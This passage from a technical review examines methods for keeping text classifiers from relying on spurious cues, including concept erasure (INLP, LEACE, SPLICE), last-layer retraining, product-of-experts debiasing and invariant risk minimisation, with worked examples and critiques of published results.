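Bulgakov attributes the higher recall to smoothing, which is supposed to reduce interference from the majority class. But the projector model made 622 mistakes, compared with 612 for the plain model. The projector model found 265 more of the positive pairs and raised 275 more false alarms, which is the same kind of effect as lowering the decision threshold.

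A rough estimate of how much a threshold could explain assumes that each model's scores for each class follow bell curves of equal width. The error rates then put the two class averages 1.64 standard deviations apart for the plain model and 1.87 apart for the projector model. Lowering the plain model's threshold until it also produced 410 false alarms would increase its recall from 45% to about 68% and its F1 to about 0.63. On this estimate, the threshold accounts for about three-quarters of the gain in recall and a little over half of the gain in F1. The remaining 8 points of recall would come from better separation of the classes.

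The estimate is sensitive to the shape of the curves. If the scores of the positive pairs were only 0.7 times as spread out as those of the negative pairs, moving the threshold could explain the whole difference. Bulgakov does not report precision and recall at every threshold, a comparison that would need no new training runs and would show whether this is the case. Bulgakov also does not report results for the plain model with a tuned threshold or with more weight on the rare class in the loss, which would show whether the projector does more than these standard remedies.

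Gradients were much larger early in training with the projector than without it. Bulgakov compares this to multigrid's coarse step, which deals with the large-scale error first. The larger gradients could have other causes, since oblique projectors can lengthen vectors and added layers contribute gradients of their own. Gururangan and colleagues found that a classifier can often guess the label in SNLI without reading the premise, so it isn't possible to tell from Bulgakov's scores whether the projector model compares the two sentences or makes better use of negation words in the second.

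### Hospital discharge notes

The last experiment is closest to the intended use because the irrelevant content is part of the original texts. Bulgakov took 17,000 discharge notes from MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records, and trained the model to predict whether a patient would return to hospital within 30 days. Half of the sampled patients did. The notes are long and repetitive, and most of their content has little to do with readmission. The limit in this experiment was 4,096 tokens.

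Bulgakov says that scores on this task typically fall between 55% and 70%. The projector model reached reasonably good scores after one epoch, and 29 more epochs didn't improve them. According to Bulgakov, this is because the projector steers training towards the best overall solution from the start, so the model needs fewer small steps.

A model that stops improving after one epoch may also have started to memorise its training notes, or may be unable to settle at a learning rate that starts at 0.005. The notes may also contain only weak evidence about who will return, which would leave little more to learn. If the projector model does as well after one epoch as the plain model does after many, the benefit is a shorter training run. To show that the layer filters out irrelevant parts of a note, Bulgakov would have to remove or replace those parts and check whether the prediction changes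 less with the projector than without it.

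## Removing an unwanted direction from the representation

Bulgakov's projector learns which part of a hidden representation to keep without anyone specifying the unwanted cue. In concept erasure, someone first identifies the cue by marking the training texts that contain it or describing it in words. A calculation on the encoder's output then finds the direction that represents the cue.

### Erasing a cue one classifier at a time

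Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, proposed iterative null-space projection (INLP), which repeats two steps. First, a linear classifier with weight vector w learns to predict the cue (for example, whether a biography describes a man or a woman) from the hidden representations. Then a projection removes the part of every representation h that lies along w. This leaves every h in the null space of w, where w·h is zero, so that classifier can no longer predict the cue. A new classifier can often still predict it from another direction, so the steps repeat until a new classifier does no better than guessing. For a binary cue, each round removes one dimension.

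The first test of INLP used word vectors, where a linear classifier could separate 7,500 "male" words from 7,500 "female" ones perfectly. After 35 rounds of INLP, its accuracy was 49.3%. Ten rounds, each removing a direction learned from data, lowered the accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten directions that people had chosen, such as "he" minus "she", left it at 80.7%. But a small nonlinear network could still recover gender from the vectors with 85.0% accuracy after all 35 rounds.

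"Null It Out" (Ravfogel et al., 2020) corrects a text classifier by freezing the encoder, erasing the cue from its output and retraining the final layer. One test used short biographies, with 28 occupations as labels and gender as the cue. The paper measures bias by the gender gap, which is the root mean square, over all occupations, of the difference between the shares of men and women in each occupation whom the classifier labels correctly. With a frozen BERT, 300 rounds of erasure reduced the gap from 0.184 to 0.095 and accuracy from 80.9% to 75.2%.

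Three hundred rounds can remove up to 300 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and some of them may carry useful evidence. In the film-review example, the first coordinate stands for "dull" and the second for "Tuesday", so the first round of erasing "Tuesday" removes the second coordinate. Both words are more common in negative reviews, so 77% of the reviews with "dull" also contain "Tuesday". The second classifier can therefore use "dull" to predict "Tuesday", and the second round removes the first coordinate too, leaving no information in the representation.

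In each round, Ravfogel and colleagues trained the cue classifier only on texts with one randomly chosen label, which avoids this problem in the example. Among negative reviews alone, "dull" does not help predict "Tuesday", so the second classifier would fail and the rounds would stop without removing "dull".

### Erasing it in one step

Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, found that one well-chosen projection removes gender information from word vectors about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and disturbs the other relations between words less. Their projection removes the direction that runs from the average vector of inputs without the cue to the average vector of inputs with it.

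Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) prove in *LEACE* that a linear classifier can't beat a constant answer at predicting the cue if, and only if, the average representation is the same for texts with and without the cue. Equal averages are sufficient because a linear classifier's average score over a group of texts equals its score for the group's average vector, so both groups get the same average score. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the score, so replacing every text's score with that average can't raise the expected loss. A constant answer therefore does at least as well as any linear classifier.

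Many linear maps make the averages equal. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the representations least, measured by mean squared distance:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average representation. W is a whitening matrix, which rescales the data so that it varies equally in all directions, and W⁺ reverses this. P is the orthogonal projection onto the directions in the whitened data that correlate with the cue. For a cue that is present or absent, the formula reduces to

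r(x) = x − c · [cᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [cᵀΣ⁻¹c]

where c is the difference between the two averages and Σ is the covariance matrix of the representations. The result is generally an oblique projection. Orthogonal projection finds the nearest point in a fixed subspace, but erasure only fixes which direction must disappear, not where the remaining vectors must lie. LEACE uses that freedom to move the vectors less.

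In the film-review example, the average position is (0.54, 1) for reviews with "Tuesday" and (−0.54, −1) for the rest. LEACE replaces the first coordinate with "dull" minus 0.54 times "Tuesday" and sets the second to zero:

| Review contains | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Both words | (1, 1) | (0.46, 0) |
| "Dull" only | (1, −1) | (1.54, 0) |
| "Tuesday" only | (−1, 1) | (−1.54, 0) |
| Neither word | (−1, −1) | (−0.46, 0) |

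Both averages are now zero. The remaining number has the same sign as "dull", so a retrained head follows "dull" and is right 80% of the time, no matter where "Tuesday" appears. But its confidence is only about 54% or 62%, compared with 80% for a classifier that uses the plain "dull" coordinate. This lower confidence matters when the head has to combine this evidence with other words in the review.

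The table also shows that the guarantee is narrow. It applies to the loss, so a linear classifier trained to predict "Tuesday" would give every review a probability of 50%. But a rule that answers "Tuesday" whenever the number is positive would still be right 77% of the time. A nonlinear classifier could do even better, because each of the four values identifies exactly one combination of words. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) describes erasure against nonlinear classifiers as largely an open problem. The linear guarantee is the relevant one for a linear head on a frozen encoder, but it holds only on the data used to calculate the eraser. Some of the cue remains in new texts, and more remains when the eraser was calculated from a small sample.

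LEACE removes far fewer dimensions than INLP. When Belrose and colleagues erased 18 part-of-speech categories from BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 and still left some part-of-speech information.

They also erased part of speech from every layer of several language models, calculating each layer's eraser after erasing from the earlier layers, because erasing from one layer changes all the later ones. The prediction error of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. With an older eraser that ignores the correlations between features, the error reached 3.24, so a poorly designed eraser can make a network appear more dependent on a feature than it is.

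On the occupation task, LEACE lowered the gender gap from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. Refitting the head on the erased representations raised accuracy to 78.1% but also raised the gap to 0.158. The head could still use gender differences that LEACE had left within each occupation.

### When the cue and the label share directions

Those leftover differences are unavoidable whenever the cue and the label are associated. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that if a representation still carries linear evidence about the label, its average can't be the same for every value of the cue both over all texts and within each label.

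Even if "Tuesday" made no difference within each label, reviews with "Tuesday" would look more negative on average, because 95% of them are negative and only 5% of the others are. LEACE cancels that difference by making negative reviews with "Tuesday" look less negative than negative reviews without it. In the example, negative reviews with "Tuesday" now average 0.06 and those without it average 1.14. Anyone who knows that a review is negative can then tell fairly well whether it contained "Tuesday".

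The overall difference between the averages for texts with and without the cue has two parts. One comes from the cue itself, within each label. The other arises because texts with the cue have a different mix of labels. This second part grows with the strength of the association between cue and label and with the distance between the labels' averages, and it points along the direction the head needs to tell the labels apart.

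Ravfogel and colleagues measured this drawback on 100,000 tweets. The label was positive or negative sentiment, and the cue was whether the author wrote African American or Standard American English. They kept both labels and both dialects equally common but varied the share of African American English among the positive tweets and reversed the proportions among the negative ones.

| Share among positive tweets | Accuracy before | Accuracy after INLP | Gap before | Gap after INLP |
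|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76% | 75% | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 60% | 78% | 74% | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| 70% | 81% | 66% | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 84% | 67% | 0.45 | 0.15 |

Erasure lowered accuracy by 1 point on the balanced data and by 17 points at 80% skew. Part of the 17-point drop is not a real loss. Accuracy before erasure rose by 8 points as the skew grew, presumably because the test tweets had the same skew and the classifier could use dialect as a shortcut. The other 9 points must come from evidence about sentiment that erasure removed along with the dialect.

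Erasing a cue can do little harm to performance when the cue is unrelated to the task. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) reports on a search for matching summaries of Swiss court cases in different languages. Erasing the language from the documents' representations improved the search in every setting except one, where it was already perfect. A summary's language gives no information about which case it describes, so erasing it removed little useful evidence.

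UNMASK found that erasing cues from fine-tuned text classifiers can lower or raise accuracy. Ravuru and Srivastava used LEACE to erase the cues that their counterfactual edits had confirmed. BERT lost about 15 points of accuracy on MultiNLI, and its accuracy on SNLI, which it had not seen in training, fell from 80.09% to 62.56%. RoBERTa, which relied on six cues to BERT's nine, lost only about 2 points on SNLI. On CivilComments, LEACE raised worst-group accuracy from 58.97% to 65.41% for BERT and from 55.66% to 64.55% for RoBERTa, averaged over three training runs. Retraining only the final layer on balanced groups did better still, reaching 71.84% for BERT.

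Geometry may explain why performance on MultiNLI suffered. Three labels have three average vectors, and three points lie in a plane, so nearly all the linear evidence about the label may sit in two of BERT's 768 dimensions. Fine-tuning pushes these averages apart. A cue that is much more common in one label, as word overlap is in entailments, then has a direction largely in that plane, and erasing the directions of nine such cues can remove a good part of it. Most cues in CivilComments are mentions of identity, which are more loosely tied to the label, so their directions should overlap less with the direction that separates toxic from harmless comments.

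### Protecting the evidence for the label

To stop a classifier from using a shortcut, it is enough that the cue makes no difference among texts with the same label. He et al. propose TC-LEACE (task-conditional LEACE) for this purpose. It calculates the cue's direction separately within each of the two labels and removes both directions, which takes out at most two dimensions. Fitting it requires texts annotated for both the cue and the label, but applying it to a new text requires neither annotation.

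In the film-review example, TC-LEACE leaves only "dull". "Dull" still predicts "Tuesday" 77% of the time, but only because both words are more common in negative reviews. Any classifier that can identify negative reviews will therefore also predict "Tuesday" to some extent.

He and colleagues tested the method on images, with the aim of protecting privacy rather than preventing shortcuts. In one test the label was a collapsed lung on a chest X-ray, and the cue was a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat the condition. About 88% of the X-rays with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the rest. TC-LEACE recovered most of the performance that a linear classifier lost under LEACE. Among X-rays with the same diagnosis, the tube was about as hard to detect as after LEACE. On photos of faces, TC-LEACE helped mainly where the cue and the label were strongly associated. The method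 should also work on text, since it needs only vectors and two sets of labels, but this would need checking, most obviously on MultiNLI.

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduces SPLICE, which keeps LEACE's guarantee over all texts and also preserves the covariance between the representation and the label exactly. Among the maps that meet both conditions, SPLICE uses the one that changes the representations least.

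In the same paper, Holstege and colleagues prove a limit on what this can achieve. If two erasers have the same kernel (the set of vectors that a projection sends to zero), a linear head refitted without a penalty on large weights makes identical predictions after either one. In the film-review example, three erasers share a kernel and so leave the same single number, "dull" minus 0.54 times "Tuesday". LEACE places that number along the horizontal axis, the projection of Haghighatkhah and colleagues places it along (1, −0.54), and SPLICE places it along (0.6, 0.9), the direction that correlates with the label. A head refitted without the penalty can use all three equally well.

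SPLICE can therefore help only when the head stays fixed or its training penalises large weights. To preserve the covariance, SPLICE may have to stretch the number a great deal. In the example, it moves a review with "dull" but not "Tuesday" from (1, −1) to about (8.1, 12.2). A small weight is then enough to use the evidence, so the penalty is smaller. But the stretching also moves vectors far from those the rest of a network was trained to handle. Holstege and colleagues report that SPLICE sometimes fails when they apply it in a network's middle layers.

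The researchers tested SPLICE on two text tasks, refitting the head with a penalty whose strength they tuned on validation data. One task was to recognise professors from biographies without using gender, and the other was to recognise toxic comments in English, German and French without using the language. They varied how strongly gender or language was associated with the label in the training data and removed the association from the test data. As the training association grew stronger, SPLICE increasingly outperformed LEACE in average and worst-group accuracy.

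With a fixed head the differences were larger, as expected from the theorem. The researchers asked Llama models to continue prompts such as "the plumber wanted that" and measured how far two properties of the profession raised the odds of "he" over "she". One property was a stereotype (plumbers are men) and the other a fact (a waiter is a man, a waitress is not). In Llama 2 7B, before either method was applied, a one-unit increase in the stereotype score multiplied the odds by 3.59, and a one-unit increase in the factual score multiplied them by 15.71. After LEACE, the two factors were 0.85 and 12.14, and after SPLICE they were 0.79 and 24.27. So SPLICE removed the effect of the stereotype but strengthened the effect of the fact. In Llama 3 8B, the factual factor fell from 19.02 to 7.68 with LEACE and to 13.43 with SPLICE.

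### Describing the cue in words

All these erasers need training texts labeled for the cue. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification Using Latent Space Geometry*, get the direction from a written description instead. Their method, PRIFT, uses a frozen E5 encoder, which represents whole passages as vectors. To correct for an author's style, the user writes a prompt such as "A text written in the style of Hemingway". E5 encodes the prompt as a unit vector v, and the dot product of v with a review's vector h measures how strongly the review shows that style.

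Most erasers remove the whole component along v. PRIFT calculates the average strength m over the training texts with the cue and removes only the deviation from it:

ĥ = h − λ(h·v − m)v

With λ = 1, the component along v becomes m. For h = (0.6, 0.8), v = (1, 0) and m = 0.2, the strength is 0.6 and the deviation is 0.4, so the corrected vector is (0.2, 0.8). Full erasure would give (0, 0.8). Both methods leave the part of h at right angles to v unchanged.

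Gao and colleagues argue that their correction preserves useful structure that full erasure would destroy. However, their main formula applies the correction for every cue to every text. If the cue directions are at right angles, all texts then end up with the same value along any given direction, which amounts to full erasure plus a constant. A linear head with an intercept can absorb the constant, so this version of the method can't differ much from full erasure.

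The paper's pseudocode instead corrects each text only for its own cue. All Hemingway-style reviews then have the same value along the Hemingway direction, while Shakespeare-style reviews keep their original values, so the averages of the two styles can still differ. Belrose and colleagues proved that a linear classifier can detect a cue exactly when such averages differ.

PRIFT may require this, because its head has one output for each combination of label and cue, such as "negative, Hemingway", and can therefore classify sentiment separately within each style. Training also uses group reweighting, which repeatedly increases the weight of whichever combination currently has the highest loss.

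Gao and colleagues tested the method on CivilComments, with the four coarse groups, and on MultiNLI, with negation as the cue. They added two small sets of reviews with deliberate shortcuts. In the Yelp set, a language model had rewritten most negative reviews in Hemingway's style and most positive ones in Shakespeare's. In the beer set, the task is to predict the rating for palate, and each review includes an unrelated passage about aroma or appearance that correlates with the rating. These are the worst-group accuracies:

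| Dataset | Ordinary training | Projection only | Reweighting only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | 57.40 | 65.76 | 63.42 | 74.12 |
| MultiNLI | 67.90 | 73.77 | 71.42 | 79.63 |
| Yelp, author's style | 81.23 | 87.80 | 85.55 | 91.15 |
| Beer, aroma or appearance | 90.00 | 82.13 | 70.03 | 93.00 |

Average accuracy changed by less than 2 points on every dataset. For CivilComments, four of the paper's tables give a worst-group figure of 74.12, but its text and one appendix table give higher ones. For Yelp, ordinary training scores 85.00 in the main comparison and 81.23 in this one.

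The ordinary-training column is a doubtful baseline. Gao and colleagues attribute that method to the *Just Train Twice* paper, and their figures for several competing methods on CivilComments and MultiNLI are identical to those in an earlier paper that used BERT. If the ordinary-training figures on these two datasets also come from BERT, the increase from 57.40 to 65.76 reflects both the projection and a change of encoder. It is safer to compare the full method with reweighting alone, where the projection adds 10.7 points on CivilComments, 8.2 on MultiNLI and 5.6 on Yelp.

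On the beer reviews, projection alone lowered worst-group accuracy by almost 8 points and reweighting alone lowered it by 20, but together they raised it by 3. Gao and colleagues attribute the combined gains to synergy, in which projection cleans the representations so that reweighting can find the right minority texts. Chance may also play a part, since the smallest group in the beer training data has only 65 reviews. Giving a lot of weight to so few texts can lead a head to overfit them, as LaBonte and colleagues found on CivilComments. The whole training set has only 1,235 reviews, so the beer result is the weakest evidence for or against the method.

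PRIFT also has to determine which cue each text has, which it does by picking the prompt whose vector is closest to the text's vector. With this automatic assignment, worst-group accuracy was 74.12% on CivilComments and 91.15% on Yelp, compared with 78.19% and 92.40% with the true cues. Losing about 1 to 4 points seems a reasonable tradeoff for not having to label the cue in each text.

The cue prompts can be loosely worded. Describing Hemingway's style as "Short, direct, and concise sentences" worked about as well as naming him. When GPT-4o read the training reviews and wrote the prompts itself, worst-group accuracy on Yelp was 89.98%. The label prompts matter much more. Each output of the head starts from the vectors of its label prompt and cue prompt, and swapping the prompts for "positive" and "negative" reduced average accuracy on Yelp to 34.25%. Training on labelled reviews would normally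 correct a bad start, so the trained head probably stays close to the prompts. PRIFT therefore depends heavily on how well the encoder already represents the labels.

Someone must still know the cue, or have a language model suggest it, and the cue must correspond to roughly one direction in the encoder's output. Gao and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

### Finding the cue from misplaced texts

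*Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents neutralizing spurious features (NSF), a method meant to work without anyone naming the irrelevant cue. NSF looks for texts whose representations are closer to the average of another class than to the average of their own. If a shortcut dominates the representation, these should be the texts in which it points to the wrong label.

Suppose the first coordinate is a relevant feature that always matches the label, with values of 1 and −1. The second is a cue with values of 2 and −2 that matches the label 95% of the time. The class averages are (1, 1.8) and (−1, −1.8). A text of the first class whose cue points the wrong way sits at (1, −2). It is 3.8 from its own class's average and about 2.0 from the other, so the method flags it.

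Within each class, NSF next averages the flagged and unflagged texts separately and takes the midpoint of the two averages. In the example, the averages are (1, −2) and (1, 2), so the midpoint is (1, 0), where the cue has cancelled out. NSF then learns a map that multiplies and shifts each coordinate separately to bring every text close to its class's midpoint. Here the map keeps the first coordinate and sets the second to zero. Finally, NSF trains a new head on equal numbers of flagged and unflagged texts, leaving out flagged texts that the map fails to bring back to their own class.

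The method works only if the cue is strong. If the cue's values were 1 and −1, the exceptional text at (1, −1) would be 1.9 from its own average and slightly over 2.0 from the other, and the method would miss it. Li and colleagues derive the exact threshold, which in this example is a cue about 1.05 times as large as the relevant feature, and they name this dependence as a limitation. Real texts can also be misplaced because they are ambiguous or mislabeled.

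The map is also limited because it scales each coordinate separately, and a cue need not line up with a single coordinate of a hidden representation. If "Tuesday" points along (0.6, 0.8), the map can remove it only by shrinking both coordinates, which also shrinks any evidence about the label in them. If the map shrinks a coordinate without setting it to zero, a new head can undo the change with a larger weight, as with Bulgakov's layer.

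Li and colleagues trained BERT in the ordinary way and then applied NSF to its representations, using validation texts with labels but no marks for the cue. These are averages over ten runs:

| Dataset | Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | Ordinary training | 92.34 | 57.06 |
| CivilComments | NSF | 87.19 | 79.51 |
| MultiNLI | Ordinary training | 82.09 | 68.11 |
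| MultiNLI | NSF | 80.43 | 73.12 |

The 22-point gain on CivilComments is large for a method that isn't given labels for which comments mention an identity. But average accuracy fell by more than 5 points, to slightly below the roughly 89% a classifier would get by calling every comment harmless. A lower decision threshold for "toxic" could produce the same pattern. Since toxic comments are rare, many of them probably lie closer to the average of the harmless ones, and NSF would flag those whether or not they involve a shortcut. Training on equal numbers of flagged and unflagged texts would then partly balance the classes.

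MultiNLI is a better test of shortcut removal because its three labels are equally common, and there worst-group accuracy rose by only 5 points.

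## Retraining only the final layer

Li and colleagues finish NSF by training a new head on a balanced set of texts. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) consists of little more than that last step. It is based on the hypothesis that ordinary training teaches the encoder the relevant features as well as the shortcut, and that the classifier relies on the shortcut mainly because of the weights the head gives them. If so, training a new head on data without the shortcut should be enough to correct the problem.

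### Evidence that the relevant features survive

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, 2022) tested the hypothesis on photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, 95% of which showed the bird against its usual background. The trained network's worst-group accuracy was 73.8%. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network reached 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on grey backgrounds. A network trained on images whose background always matched the bird scored 38.4% on ordinary images and 94% on grey ones, so it could recognise the birds, but the background dominated its scores on ordinary images.

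They also made images by joining an easy digit to a harder picture. When the digit agreed with the label in every training image, the network scored 0% on images whose two halves disagreed. A new linear classifier trained on the network's hidden representations could still identify the harder half when that half was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not reliably when it was a photograph of a car or truck. When the digit disagreed with the label in 1% of the training images, the new classifier could identify the photographs too.

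Deep feature reweighting (DFR) can use only the information that reaches the last layer. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) point out that networks sometimes discard relevant attributes before that layer. They trained the new classifier on features selected from all layers, which raised worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks.

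### Deep feature reweighting step by step

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way.
2. Sort held-out examples into groups by label and cue.
3. Keep all of the smallest group and an equally large random sample of each other group.
4. Discard the old head and fit a new one to the frozen encoder's vectors by logistic regression. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights sets many of them to zero.
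5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with ten random samples and average the ten heads.

Suppose there are 1,000 held-out film reviews, half of them negative. "Tuesday" agrees with the label in 95% of them and disagrees in 25 negative and 25 positive reviews, so the balanced set has 100 reviews, 25 from each of the four groups. "Tuesday" agrees with the label in exactly half of these, so its best weight is ln(0.5/0.5) = 0, while "dull" keeps its weight of 1.39. The new head is right 80% of the time in every group. Without the penalty, a head with 768 weights could fit chance patterns in the 100 reviews.

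On MultiNLI, DFR raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 65.9% to 74.7% and lowered average accuracy by less than one percentage point. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy rose from 55.6% to 70.1%, but average accuracy fell from 92.1% to 87.2%. Group DRO, which needs cue labels for the whole training set and concentrates on the group with the highest loss, reached a worst-group accuracy of 77.7% on MultiNLI and 69.9% on CivilComments.

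It was unclear why retraining the final layer helped so much, because some researchers had seen gains even without balancing the groups. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* tested whether neural collapse was responsible, and found that it didn't seem to occur within the usual number of training epochs. The balance of the held-out set explained the gains much better. Retraining on data with the same mix of groups as the training set brought no improvement. This fits the film-review example, where "Tuesday" would get its weight of 2.94 again.

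### Balancing without cue labels

Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) balances the groups indirectly. It weights each held-out example in proportion to exp(−γp), where p is the probability that the first classifier gave to the correct label and γ is a constant. It also balances the classes.

In the film-review example, a γ of about 3.6 gives the reviews in which "Tuesday" misleads just enough weight to match the others, so the new head ignores the word. But AFR can't distinguish an example that contradicts a shortcut from one that is simply hard. The first classifier is also less confident on reviews in which "dull" misleads, so those gain weight too, and the weight on "dull" falls from 1.39 to 0.80.

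Zhou and Zhu (2024) build on the same idea in *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective*. Their method, CCR, first trains BERT with a penalty that reduces correlation between the numbers in the final hidden representation. It then freezes the encoder, splits each class into texts the network classified correctly and texts it did not, and retrains the final layer, weighting each text in inverse proportion to the size of its part. An extra term is meant to favour numbers in the representation that are necessary and sufficient for the label. In one run per dataset, worst-group accuracy was 70.7% on CivilComments and 75.2% on MultiNLI, compared with 68.7% and 73.4% for AFR.

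The causal part is the least convincing. The extra term deletes each number in turn and compares the head's predictions. This measures what the head uses, which may be a shortcut. The published formula also subtracts the probability of a wrong answer after the deletion, where the standard bound subtracts the probability of a right one. It therefore rewards heads whose answers stay right after the deletion, which is the opposite of necessity. On the Yelp reviews with authors' styles, the term alone raised worst-group accuracy by 0.8 points, the weighting alone by 0.7, the decorrelation alone by 1.6, and all three together by 3.7.

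### Training alongside a biased model

Someone who knows the shortcut can also leave the training data as it is and pair the classifier with a deliberately biased one. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, first train a simple bias-only model that sees nothing but the shortcut, such as the words that two sentences share. They then train the main network so that the two models predict the label together. For each label, they multiply the main network's probability p by the bias-only model's probability b and rescale the results to add up to one:

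p̂ ∝ p · b

This is a product of experts. After training, they discard the bias-only model and use the main network alone.

Suppose the bias-only model detects heavy word overlap and gives entailment a probability of 0.8 and the other two labels 0.1 each, while the untrained main network gives each label a third. The normalized product is 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. If the pair is an entailment, the loss is only 0.22, and the main network receives a small gradient. If the pair is neutral, the loss is 2.30, and the larger gradient pushes the main network to learn what makes this pair different. In ordinary training, both pairs would start with a loss of 1.10.

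In the film-review example, the bias-only model supplies the 2.94 for "Tuesday". The combined loss is then lowest when the main network gives "dull" a weight of 1.39 and "Tuesday" a weight of zero, even though the training data is just as skewed.

The calculation assumes that, within each label, the shortcut is independent of everything else in the text. Clark and colleagues broke this assumption by adding two tokens to MultiNLI pairs. One at the start of the hypothesis usually matched the label, and another at the end marked the pairs in which the first token was random. The main network learned to subtract the bias-only model's answer in the marked pairs. When tested alone, it assigned a probability of 22.5% to the label that the first token indicated, instead of the 33% expected from a network that ignored that token.

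Clark and colleagues fixed this with a learned factor that sets how much the bias-only model counts for each pair, which brought the probability to 34.5%. But the network sometimes set the factor to zero and learned the shortcut itself. They discouraged this with a further penalty, whose strength they had to tune on the test data.

*HANS*, the test set of misleading word overlap, is often used to test such methods. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) trains the bias-only model and the main model at the same time. It reports that BERT gained 4.4 points on HANS from a product of experts and 7.4 from a variant that gives less weight to pairs the bias-only model already gets right. These researchers also used the test data to choose their models.

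A network can still encode a misleading cue after its accuracy improves. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) reports that every method tested improved accuracy on misleading HANS pairs, but that probes could extract the overlap cue more easily from the corrected networks than from the original. Training a new final layer on a corrected encoder could therefore bring the shortcut back.

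### The same cues on two tasks

Ravuru and Srivastava compared these approaches using UNMASK's cues, which need no human labels. These are BERT's average results over three training runs:

| Method | CivilComments, worst group | MultiNLI, worst group | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 58.97 | 62.07 | 52.41 |
| New head on balanced groups | 71.84 | 37.93 | No gain |
| Whole network retrained on balanced groups | 67.03 | 68.58 | 56.84 |
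| Product of experts | 65.96 | 71.26 | 63.84 |
| Product of experts with group weighting | 64.66 | 73.18 | 64.99 |

On CivilComments, the new head did best and lowered average accuracy by only 1.6 points. Its worst-group accuracy was slightly above the 70.1% that Kirichenko and colleagues reached with hand-labelled identities. RoBERTa gained more, rising from 55.66% to 72.12%.

On MultiNLI, the new head lowered BERT's average accuracy by 3.4 points. The worst group has only 87 test pairs, and BERT classified about 33 of them correctly (37.93%) with the new head, compared with 54 before. RoBERTa's worst-group accuracy hardly changed. LEACE did about as badly as the new head on BERT's worst group.

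The largest gain on HANS, 12.58 points, came from a product of experts that also gave more weight to rare combinations of label and cue. The plain product of experts gained 11.43 points, and results varied by more than 4 points between runs, so the weighting may add nothing. The corrected BERT still got only 19.3% right when the misleading cue was an unbroken run of shared words. In one run, a bias-only model built from single words also raised accuracy on HANS to 60.5%. That model can't detect overlap between two sentences, so much of the gain may not depend on modelling the overlap.

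### Why the ranking reverses

Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that the shortcuts in MultiNLI are syntactic patterns spread over three labels, which a new head on a frozen encoder can't separate from the evidence. They argue that in CivilComments the encoder already separates the classes well and the cues are concentrated in the toxic class. The table gives this explanation some support. On MultiNLI, retraining the whole network on the same balanced groups worked much better than retraining only the head, while on CivilComments it worked worse.

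Class balance is another possible explanation. About 11% of CivilComments is toxic, but toxic comments make up half of the training data when the groups are equal in size, so the head predicts "toxic" more often. That improves accuracy on toxic comments that mention Christianity, the group that did worst after ordinary training. When the researchers built groups from a list of insults with no identity terms, worst-group accuracy still rose from 58.97% to 64.80%, although results varied widely between runs. MultiNLI's labels are already balanced, so this gain isn't available there.

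A method can raise worst-group accuracy without improving average accuracy across groups. On CivilComments, the product of experts raised worst-group accuracy by 7 points, but its unweighted average over the 16 groups was 77.64%, compared with 77.67% for ordinary training, because losses in some groups cancelled gains in others.

Neither explanation accounts for the gain of almost 9 points that Kirichenko and colleagues got by training a new head on MultiNLI. They used held-out pairs and one hand-labelled cue, whereas Ravuru and Srivastava used training pairs and the nine cues BERT relied on. The encoder has already fitted its training pairs, including those in which a shortcut gives the wrong label, so they are a poor guide to how it represents new pairs. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reusing training data worked significantly worse than using held-out data. Repeating the UNMASK comparison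 with held-out pairs would test whether the choice of data explains the difference.

The choice of penalty also matters. With the original DFR recipe, BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI was 51.5%, 72.1% and 79.7% in three runs, while RoBERTa's stayed at about 87.4%. Ravuru and Srivastava blame the penalty on the absolute size of weights, which reversed the sign of some cues' weights in BERT. For their main results, they penalized squared weights instead.

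### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which dates from 2019, doesn't require anyone to name the cue. It requires training data from at least two environments, such as different websites or periods, in which the shortcut predicts the label with different strength. Relevant evidence should predict the label equally well in all of them. A widely used version minimises

Σₑ [ Rᵉ(f) + λ · (dRᵉ(w·f)/dw at w = 1)² ]

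where Rᵉ is the average loss in environment e, f is the classifier's output in logits and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The number w multiplies every logit. If the derivative is zero, making all the scores larger or smaller would not lower the loss in that environment.

Suppose "Tuesday" agrees with the label in 90% of the reviews from one website and 70% from another, while "dull" agrees in 80% from both. A head that uses only "Tuesday" does best on the pooled reviews with a weight of ln 4 = 1.39, which is too small for the first website and too large for the second. The derivatives of the two websites' losses with respect to a multiplier on the head's output are therefore −0.14 and +0.14. With λ = 100, the penalty, λ times the sum of their squares, adds about 3.8 to a total loss of 1.0. A head that uses only "dull", with the same weight, has the same loss and no penalty.

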